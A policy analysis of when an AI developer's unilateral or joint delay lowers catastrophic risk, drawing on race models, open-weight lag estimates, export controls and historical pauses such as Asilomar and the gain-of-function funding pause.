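The argument against waiting works only if rivals are close enough to overtake during the delay. They must also be more likely to cause a catastrophe, because they are careless or would use the technology for worse ends. Finally, being first must bring lasting power. Otherwise, the worse developer can do much the same harm when it gets the technology a little later.

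### A calculation with two developers

Suppose a catastrophe follows with a probability of 2 percent if developer A is first and 20 percent if developer B is. If A has an 80 percent chance of being first, the total risk is

0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

Suppose A waits a year on its own and its chance of being first falls to 50 percent. The total risk then rises to 11 percent. If safety research during that year is very successful and halves both risks, the total falls to 5.5 percent, which is almost the same as if A had not waited. A joint delay that keeps the 80/20 odds and halves both risks reduces the total to 2.8 percent.

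Halving both risks is a generous assumption for a unilateral delay. B isn't waiting, so B's technology gets safer only if B adopts what A's researchers find. If B ignores their work, the total is 10.5 percent, nearly as bad as if A had wasted the year.

The result also depends on how much worse B is. With these odds, a unilateral delay that halves both parties' risks is worthwhile if B is less than 11 times as dangerous as A. If the delay halves only A's risk, the limit is about 1.8 times. Anyone who argues that waiting is a mistake because a rival is worse therefore also has to say how much worse, and whether the rival would use the safety research.

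The fall from 80 to 50 percent is also an assumption. If A knew it was two years ahead, it could wait one year and still be first. Waiting becomes dangerous when the delay is about as long as the lead, or when A doesn't know how long its lead is.

### When the rival gets it soon afterwards

The calculation so far includes only the risk from the developer who gets the technology first. This makes sense if that developer can stop everyone else from misusing it, or if only the first use is dangerous. But suppose B gets the technology six months after A and is just as dangerous as if it had been first. The world then faces both risks, for a total of 1 − 0.98 × 0.80, or 21.6 percent, whoever gets it first.

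Many cases fall in between. The second developer might be half as dangerous as it would have been if it had got the technology first, for instance because others have had some time to build protection. The table compares the three possibilities.

| | Only the first developer matters | The second is half as dangerous | The second is just as dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 5.6% | 13.6% | 21.6% |
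| Unilateral delay, no safety gain | 11% | 16.3% | 21.6% |
| Unilateral delay, both risks halved | 5.5% | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| Joint delay, both risks halved | 2.8% | 6.9% | 10.9% |

If the technology spreads quickly and stays just as dangerous, A loses nothing by giving up its lead, and a unilateral delay is as good as a joint one. This still depends on B using the safety research. If B doesn't, halving A's risk alone lowers the total risk only from 21.6 to 20.8 percent.

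The argument about who gets the technology first is strongest when the winner gains lasting control over the others. But A might abuse that control or lock in bad institutions, so anyone who relies on this version of the argument should include that danger in A's 2 percent.

### How much safety a lead allows

The probabilities above are fixed, but developers in a real race choose how careful to be and respond to each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. They say the model also applies to other technologies where being first gives a large advantage.

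Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum μ. Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise works as intended.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

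Suppose all teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can win only with a safety level below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of at most s − Δ. Letting the leader win gives it s × (1 − e). The second team therefore doesn't try to overtake as long as s is no higher than

s = Δ ÷ e

In this model, when the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.4. If it loses half its lead, that maximum falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 60 to 80 percent. Any delay uses up the lead, whether or not the time goes to precautions, so a leader that pauses without making its technology safer will have to take fewer precautions later.

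Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams and enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Enmity between teams always makes the race more dangerous, and adding teams usually does. The race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut its precautions, but without such information, cutting them would only slightly improve its odds of winning. The danger also falls as μ rises, because skill then matters more than risk-taking.

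The percentages depend on an arbitrary scale for capability and safety, so they are not forecasts. The model also gives the whole prize to the highest score, however small the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance raises the chance of winning more. Armstrong and colleagues' race is an extreme case, so it may exaggerate the danger where a narrow lead brings little advantage.

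### When a laggard cuts corners

A smaller lead always makes the leader less careful in that model, but *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that closing the gap can also make a race safer.

In the model, two states compete to deploy a technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and some chance of moving up a level in each period. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk. A state at level 2 can wait, deploy the most capable version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy a crude version that it barely understands.

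Winning is worth 0, losing is worth −e, and a disaster is worth −1 to both states. Enmity, e, is between 0 and 1, so each state would rather lose than cause a disaster.

A simplified version shows when the state that is behind will gamble. Suppose the leader is certain to win unless the laggard deploys its crude version now. This attempt has a chance w of winning and a chance d of causing a disaster, and if it does neither, the leader wins. The laggard does better by gambling than by waiting if

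e × (w + d) > d

If d is 10 percent and w is 20 percent, the laggard gambles whenever enmity is above one third. If w is only 1 percent, it gambles only when enmity is above 0.91. So a laggard cuts corners when it badly wants to avoid losing and its crude technology has a reasonable chance of working.

If this laggard catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands better. In one case Stafford and colleagues compute, this reduces the chance of disaster from 11 percent to 1 percent per attempt. They compare it to a footrace, where a runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cutting a corner, while runners who are level can hope to win fairly.

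When there is less enmity or the technology is weaker, the laggard stays out of the race until it catches up. Closing the gap makes the race more dangerous in these cases because a second state becomes willing to deploy. The danger is often lowest when the laggard is so far behind that it gives up.

The effect of a unilateral delay by the leader therefore depends on the rival. If the rival is hostile and already capable enough to gamble on a risky version, letting it catch up may lower the shared risk, though the leader becomes less likely to win. If the rival is too far behind to try, the delay may bring it into the race. The leader may instead deploy a risky version early to end the race before the rival causes a disaster.

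#### Safety research that encourages risk-taking

The model also gives reason to doubt the assumption that a year of safety research would halve both risks, because states may respond to the research by taking more risks, like the laboratory in *Notes on risk compensation*. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most capable version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 percent. Between 17 and 20 percent, the laggard holds back, and above 20 percent, the leader also holds back while it is ahead. Reducing this chance from 21 to 16 percent could therefore make a disaster more likely overall.

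A much larger reduction would help, because once both states are deploying their most capable versions anyway, making those versions safer can only lower the risk. Stafford and colleagues conclude that it is sometimes better to hold back small safety advances until researchers have made larger ones. This conflicts with the advice to share safety research with rivals during a delay. Sharing is most clearly useful when the rival would deploy the technology anyway, which is more likely when enmity is high.

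Reducing enmity never increases the danger in either model. Stafford and colleagues therefore warn other countries against simply trying to widen or narrow the gap between two great powers. They suggest it may work better to build institutions that create trust, or to press both sides not to deploy an especially risky technology.

### How long a lead lasts in AI

These models show why the length of a lead matters. In AI, researchers can estimate a lead by comparing closed models, which people can use only through a company's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

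Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures an open-weight model's lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

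Other measures give longer lags. The research group Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cyber capabilities, Lee and Barry (2026) found a lag of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai). In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute found a cyber lag of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

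The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One likely reason is that developers can tune their models to public tests. If so, the shorter figures understate the lag.

The leading company's lead over its nearest competitor is probably shorter than its lead over open-weight models, because other closed models rank between the leader and the best open-weight model. But companies may have stronger models that they haven't released, as Raschka notes, so the leading company could be further ahead than these figures suggest.

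Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview the first AI model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish on its own, and gave it only to trusted defenders. Five months after Anthropic announced the model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at the company (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the defenders had used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. They also reported that GLM-5.3 had similarly strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated tests. The delay in general access gave defenders a useful head start, but a plan that needed a full year would have failed.

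### The dispute over distillation

If the leader stopped for four months, a follower three months behind still might not take the lead. That depends on how much of the follower's progress comes from copying. Many people suspect Chinese companies of catching up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

Suppose the leader stops for six months and the follower starts three months behind. If the follower advances independently at the leader's old pace, it ends up three months ahead. If it advances at half that pace without new models to copy, the two end up level. If it can only copy, it never passes the leader, and the leader's unilateral delay works almost like a joint one.

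The evidence on Kimi K3 supports a view between these extremes. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thinks distillation from Anthropic's Claude clearly explains part of the model's success but far from all of it, and he also credits the model's unusually large size. Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3* reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said distillation alone couldn't explain the performance. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation accounts for their progress. A pause by American companies would therefore probably slow Chinese ones somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

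Copying also weakens the case for racing. In a column on interest.co.nz, the economist Kenneth Rogoff notes that American companies' main argument against regulation is that it would make the country lose ground to China. He replies that if China can eventually imitate or steal every major American breakthrough, a permanent race to build more powerful AI is a recipe for disaster. His point moves AI closer to the right-hand column of the earlier table, where being first makes little difference. The argument is weaker if a lead of a few months could be decisive, for example because the leader's AI speeds up further AI research so much that nobody can catch up.

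### Export controls as a delay imposed on one side

A country can try to delay its rival instead of waiting itself. In 2022 the United States tightened its restrictions on selling semiconductors to China, partly to keep the Chinese military from using them in new weapons. Chinese companies have rented computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Commerce Department has since tightened the rules on such rentals too.

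Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes reports from November 2026 that Zhipu had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. The article suggests that the gap between Chinese and Western models could grow to about nine months, from three to six, especially if American companies also prevent distillation.

Chip controls can limit the use of a model as well as its development. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* notes that Kimi K3 is about 1.56 terabytes and that one recommended setup uses at least 64 specialized chips. Most people who download the weights can't run them on their own machines. A small criminal group may therefore have to wait longer to use such a model than a government or a large company would, although it might rent the chips.

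If controls raise A's chance of being first from 80 to 90 percent in the earlier example, the risk falls from 5.6 to 3.8 percent. The controls could reduce the risk further if A used its longer lead for safety work. A developer with a nine-month lead could stop for six months and probably still be ahead. If A keeps racing at full speed, the 2 percent risk from its own development stays the same.

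Controls may also increase hostility. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, if controls lengthen the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raise enmity from 0.5 to 0.75, the highest safety level the leader can risk is still 0.4, so the controls have not improved safety. Stafford and colleagues' results suggest that controls could also be dangerous if they push a capable rival back just far enough to make it desperate.

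The effect may not last either. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, is moving from foreign chips to Huawei's. The more the controls encourage Chinese companies to build their own chip supply, the less power the United States has to impose a delay later, which is a reason to use the extra time early.

### Waiting together

A joint delay avoids the main problem with waiting alone, provided it includes everyone who could reach the capability before it ends. If the leading American companies stopped together for a year while Chinese companies continued, the Americans as a group would still be waiting alone. On Raschka's figures, the best open-weight developer would catch up with them in about three months if it kept up its pace.

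In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI models. According to TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, his plan called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, common safety standards and limits on progress among companies in democratic countries, and an effort to include authoritarian governments as far as possible. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said they agreed within hours. President Trump dismissed the concerns, saying that "whoever wins with AI wins".

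Later that month, six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, independent audits, oversight by company boards and regular meetings to set standards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The controls, audits and oversight could make each developer more careful. But the accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements, and none of its reported terms limits the speed of development. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #83* that a separate campaign, Team Human, is demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

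Companies can't agree to limit the pace of AI development unless they can measure it. In November 2026, OpenAI published data on how well its models predict text, hoping to provide a scientific basis for future efforts to pace development. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also by Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who acknowledged that competitors can now see more clearly where the company stands but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

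In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this kind of openness can make a race more dangerous, but they also warn that secrecy can prevent the trust that an agreement needs. Information about rivals is therefore risky if companies use it only to judge how far they can cut corners, but valuable if they use it to check that everyone is keeping to a joint limit. OpenAI has accepted the risk although no such limit exists yet.

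A country that is behind also needs a reason to agree. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a pact in which the laggard gives up a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Sometimes each side does better by keeping such a pact than by breaking it, so no outside enforcer is needed. When being ahead brings large rewards, though, the pact works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A leader that wants such a pact should therefore consider how a change in its lead would affect the chance of getting one.

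### Mistaken claims about rivals

The case against waiting depends on beliefs about rivals, and those beliefs are often wrong. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state that overestimates its rival's technology may put too much into capability and too little into safety. But a state that learns it is far behind may give up, which lowers the risk. During the Second World War, the United States built an atomic bomb partly because it feared Germany would, although Germany never came close to having one.

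Suppose A has a 90 percent chance of being first, so the total risk is 3.8 percent, but A wrongly believes B is about to overtake it. A drops some precautions, which raises its own risk from 2 to 6 percent and its chance of being first to 95 percent. The total risk rises to 6.7 percent. If B sees A hurrying and drops precautions too, so that its risk rises from 20 to 30 percent, the total reaches 7.2 percent. B's hurrying also starts to make A's false belief look true.

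*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes the weakening of standards for acceptable risk in AI as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Cold War analyses of nuclear systems established risk limits that engineers still use for other dangerous technologies, but governments have not agreed on any for AI. Without a fixed limit, a developer can more easily justify a little more risk each time a rival appears to be catching up.

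People who oppose regulation also have a motive to exaggerate a rival's progress. Mowshowitz says some commentators presented Kimi K3 as proof that Chinese models were catching up because they wanted to argue against anything that might slow American companies. He estimated that Kimi K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models, and noted that a preliminary score was exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

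The claim that a rival is careless needs checking as well. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that Zhipu delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks for additional safety testing. Zhipu then published the weights of a model that refused none of the attacks in one set of tests, so the delay doesn't make it as careful as its American competitors. But the delay suggests that the company responds to some safety concerns, which matters for whether it might join an agreement or adopt other developers' research.

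Based on the December 2026 figures, a leading AI company that waited alone for a year would very probably lose its lead unless its rivals depended heavily on copying it. There is much weaker evidence on how much more dangerous those rivals would be than the leader. In the example with two developers, that ratio determines whether waiting helps.

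## What deliberate delays have achieved

The calculations so far take the length of a delay as given, but a delay may end much sooner than planned. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom thought it "probably impossible" to stop people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, at least in a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. Nielsen replied that an imperfect ban can still help, as a door lock does.

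### What a leaky ban can do

Suppose twenty laboratories could make a dangerous organism, and each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any given year. On average, the first one succeeds after about a year and a half. If a ban leads eighteen of them to stop, the average wait grows to about ten years. If other researchers need five years to develop a vaccine, the chance that they finish before any laboratory makes the organism rises from under 1 percent to 60 percent.

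The ban is therefore well worth having even though two laboratories ignore it. But if nobody ever develops a vaccine, there is a 99 percent chance that one of those laboratories makes the organism within fifty years. An imperfect ban gives people time to develop defenses, and Bostrom's pessimism is justified if they don't use that time.

Breaches of a ban also matter less when the harm grows with how much the technology is used. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, countries agreed to stop producing the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions soon fell, and the breach set back the ozone layer's recovery only slightly.

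Korzekwa (2023) summarises case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, a colleague at the research group AI Impacts, in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (later renamed *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*). Korzekwa points out that someone worried about nuclear waste would probably consider two power plants about twice as bad as one, whereas a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, regulating AI as effectively as nuclear power has been regulated would not be enough.

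Nuclear power also shows that a government can delay a technology without banning it. Italy banned nuclear power, but in the United States, according to Korzekwa, safety oversight made plants ten times as expensive to build. When costs rise this much, few companies want to build, so the government doesn't have to catch anyone breaking a rule.

To judge a past delay, it helps to know how long it lasted, what people did with the time, who kept developing the technology anyway, and what happened afterwards. What happened afterwards is the hardest to interpret, because if no disaster followed, the delay may have prevented one or there may never have been much danger.

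### Secrecy about graphite

In early 1939, the physicist Leo Szilard feared that a nuclear chain reaction could lead to a bomb, and asked colleagues in several countries not to publish their results on the subject. The attempt failed because one group, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's in Paris, refused. In April the group published an estimate of how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus gives off, and within days German scientists wrote to their government about the possibility of a new explosive.

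A second attempt at secrecy was more successful. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In the spring of 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson at Columbia University found that carbon absorbs so few neutrons that graphite might work. Szilard wanted the measurement kept secret. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him to.

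In January 1941, Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen tested graphite in Heidelberg and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, probably because their samples contained impurities. The German programme relied on heavy water instead, which came mainly from a plant in occupied Norway. Norwegian commandos damaged the plant in February 1943, and American bombers attacked it that November. Germany never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction, which Fermi's team had achieved with graphite in December 1942.

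Szilard's secrecy may have had little to do with Germany's failure to build a reactor. The American measurement of graphite might have alerted Bothe to his mistake, but the historian Mark Walker has argued that Germany rejected graphite because of its cost. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities were to blame for Bothe's result. Army officials still thought it would be too expensive to make graphite pure enough while heavy water seemed to be available.

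The dates also suggest that the secrecy had a limited effect on the war. The United States took a little over five years to get from the graphite measurement to its first bomb test in July 1945, with an industrial effort that Germany could not have matched. Even if German scientists had read Fermi's result in the summer of 1940 and worked at the American pace, they would have finished after Germany surrendered in May 1945. But Szilard couldn't know in 1940 when the war would end, and keeping one number secret was a small sacrifice.

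The secrecy imposed a delay on a rival, like the export controls on computer chips. The Americans continued their own work as fast as they could, so the secrecy did not delay the invention of nuclear weapons.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different species and put it into bacteria. Some worried that a common gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and give people cancer. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would insert DNA from animal viruses.

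The moratorium lasted until the following February, when about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions where the likely danger was greater. Riskier experiments would require sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside them. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous pathogens. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules for the research it funded.

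Nobody is known to have broken the moratorium, but at least one group broke the rules that followed. In 1977, researchers in San Francisco who were trying to copy the insulin gene used carrier DNA that the NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

In a more serious evasion, the Soviet Union secretly set up Biopreparat, a biological weapons organisation, at about the time of the moratorium. Its scientists later used genetic engineering to make pathogens more resistant to antibiotics. Korzekwa gives Soviet biological weapons research as the best example of a government doing something widely considered unethical because it thinks it can get away with it. The moratorium was about accidents, and the Asilomar organisers left weapons off the agenda, so they can't fairly be blamed for failing to stop Biopreparat. But the Soviet programme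 counts against citing Asilomar as proof that scientists can hold back a dangerous capability.

The pause barely delayed the benefits. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982. The NIH began relaxing its rules in the late 1970s as evidence accumulated that ordinary experiments were safe. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the moratorium and thought the fears had been unfounded.

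If Watson was right, there was no disaster for the pause to prevent. Pausing was still reasonable, since nobody knew that in 1974 and waiting seven months did little harm. The pause was useful because the method already existed, so biologists could design precautions for actual experiments. It also helped that the field was small and that most of its American members depended on the same funder.

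### The pause in gain-of-function funding

Here, gain-of-function research means altering a pathogen in ways that may make it spread more easily or cause worse disease. In 2011, two teams reported that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. In January 2012, influenza researchers announced a voluntary pause that was meant to last sixty days but lasted about a year.

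The US government imposed a longer pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals through airborne infection, and asked scientists who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted three years and initially affected 21 projects, but the NIH later allowed ten to continue, leaving eleven on hold for most of that time.

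The government used the pause to commission a thousand-page assessment of the research's risks and benefits from the company Gryphon Scientific. Gryphon could compare the risks of different experiments, but it had too little data on how often laboratory workers make mistakes to say with confidence how large the risks were. An advisory board then recommended closer review of a small class of projects. In December 2017, the NIH lifted the pause, and the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a special review for proposals likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through that review over the next several years.

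The pause applied only to American government money, so laboratories with other funding could continue. Its reach also depended on how officials interpreted a one-sentence definition that left a lot to judgement. In 2016, NIH officials decided that the pause didn't cover a project, partly carried out in Wuhan, that combined parts of different bat coronaviruses. The NIH has since said that the viruses in that project were too distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19 to have been its source.

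The pause in gain-of-function funding lasted about five times as long as the recombinant DNA moratorium and settled less. The biologists at Asilomar agreed on physical precautions that laboratories could adopt, while the main result in 2017 was a new committee procedure. In May 2025, President Trump ordered another halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which suggests that the first pause had not resolved the dispute. Researchers could have collected the missing data on laboratory accidents during those three years, but that would have required a dedicated programme as well as a pause.

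### The call not to create mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life on Earth uses mostly one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to attack it. If so, it could spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants. The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe.

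Some of these scientists had previously hoped to create mirror life themselves, which gave their warning unusual weight. They thought the capability was at least ten years away, which made it easier to agree to wait, since no laboratory had to abandon a nearly finished project and no company was selling a product. Korzekwa concludes that scientists have the most influence over a technology when it is at an early stage, and doubts that a taboo would work as well in AI, where many people have already invested their careers.

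It is hard to decide where research towards mirror cells should stop. Individual mirror-image molecules can't reproduce, and some could make long-lasting medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, would help scientists produce larger molecules of this kind. Researchers disagree about whether to build one, since it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Stopping earlier gives a wider safety margin but rules out more research that would be useful.

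In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warned that the international community still had no plan to address the risk from mirror bacteria. The call for restraint was only two years old by December 2026. Even if everyone has complied, that is weak evidence that the restraint will last, because the researchers who made the call didn't expect anyone to be able to make a mirror bacterium by then. The restraint won't really be tested until a single laboratory can afford the remaining steps. Unlike the other biological pauses, this one has no planned end, so it should be judged as a conditional ban.

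### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government promptly and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also called the discovery new and valid and said it concerned algorithms in use.

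OpenAI and Anthropic are holding back knowledge while other people install protection. DT Next's *OpenAI, Anthropic to push forward post-quantum migration to first half of 2027* reports that the companies have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Newer standards designed to resist quantum computers already exist. They rely on different mathematics and don't share the weaknesses. Both companies had planned to finish switching their own systems in several years and now intend to do so in the first half of 2027.

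This is a short delay with a defined use, and anyone can check whether organisations are making the switch. It needs to last only until the systems that matter have switched. Those that switch late will still be exposed when the methods become known, and switching can't protect messages that somebody has already recorded.

The main danger is that somebody else finds the same weaknesses first. Two companies found them independently, which suggests that a third could. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best public closed ones, although the models that found these weaknesses are unreleased and may be further ahead. A deadline in the first half of 2027 is therefore sensible but leaves little room for slippage.

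Complete secrecy is also hard to maintain. Mowshowitz's *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* gives a small example involving a separate set of Anthropic papers, which the company planned to publish anyway. On November 29, Charles Hoskinson, who said he had been briefed on the research, posted a coded fingerprint of a paper's title, and by the next morning someone had worked out the title from it. Preparations can also give information away, because attackers have a better idea of where to look if companies hurry to replace a particular algorithm.

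#### Whether to pause the research as well

The US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly asked AI companies both to withhold some discoveries about cryptography and to limit their search for more. According to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*, it wanted the companies to do such research only through tightly defined teams that coordinate closely with the agency. A Turkish report of an Axios story, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, adds that the NSA also asked Google, and that it is not publicly known which companies complied. The news agency AFP, in Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), took the joint statement as a sign that the two companies were continuing their tests.

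The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully, particularly when organisations need time to respond, but she opposes slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). People trust a cryptographic system because it has survived many attempts to break it, so less research would leave them relying on systems whose flaws nobody has found yet. She also doubts that mathematical discoveries can be confined to one country or a few laboratories.

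Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument is good. The weaknesses were there all along, so finding them early lets defenders replace a system that an enemy might already be able to break. A pause would delay both the danger and the knowledge needed to protect against it.

A pause may slow adversaries down even if it doesn't prevent them from making the same discoveries, especially if they learn by copying American models or stealing American research. A few months could be enough for important systems to switch, so the argument that adversaries will make the discoveries anyway is less convincing. The request for small, closely supervised teams may therefore be more reasonable than a complete halt, because defenders would still learn about weaknesses and fewer people could leak them.

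The companies don't withhold everything. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a new digital signature scheme, and another on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them helped cryptographers without giving criminals anything they could exploit. Withholding only discoveries that could harm people is also easier to keep up, because few researchers have to give up publishing.

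### Technologies that people declined to pursue

Most of these cases are formal pauses, but AI Impacts has also looked for technologies that people passed up without necessarily planning a delay. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back out of concern about harm that wouldn't directly affect them. *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, also from AI Impacts, lists three cases that Heninger investigated.

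| Technology | What held it back | Estimated value at stake | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Since 1974 or 2006 |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Political decisions, and local opposition that grew into national movements | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Since 1964, 1987 or 2011 |
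| Vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose | Ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Since 1974 |

These are large sums, and Korzekwa estimates that geoengineering would cost only about a thousandth of what it might be worth. So people do sometimes pass up technologies that would be valuable to society. But those who could have introduced these technologies might not have received much of that value. A vaccine maker, for example, doesn't earn the full value of the lives it saves. Korzekwa can't say whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and considers this uncertainty the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to it.

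Reputation and blame explain these delays more than enforcement does. A drug company that infected volunteers in violation of medical ethics would lose its reputation as well as paying fines. Regulators are blamed for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they lean towards refusing. Memorable accidents help sustain opposition for decades, as Fukushima has done with nuclear power.

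Such norms are often local. France built many nuclear plants while Italy banned them, so anyone who wants a worldwide delay can't rely on public opinion in one country. Scientific communities cross borders, but a few respected people can quickly change scientists' minds. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold within two years.

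Heninger's cases also show how a delay can prevent the learning that would end it. Opponents of geoengineering experiments say that nobody has shown the technology to be safe, but researchers can't show that it is safe without experiments. In nuclear power, each doubling of capacity at first lowered the cost of a plant by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and protest led companies to build fewer plants and try fewer small design changes, so engineers learned more slowly how to build plants cheaply and safely. These delays kept the rate of safety progress in the waiting-time formula low.

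All three delays may have done more harm than good. Countries that rejected nuclear power often burned more coal, whose pollution kills people every year. Slower vaccine trials lengthened a pandemic. Geoengineering might prove protective or dangerous. These cases are evidence that societies can hold technologies back, but not that they choose the right ones to hold back.

### Why the historical evidence is weak

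There are very few cases. Suppose the graphite secrecy, the three biological delays and the cryptographic delay all counted as successes. Even if delays failed 45 percent of the time, five successes in a row would happen about one time in twenty. Counting all five is generous, because two are still in progress and the effect of a third is disputed.

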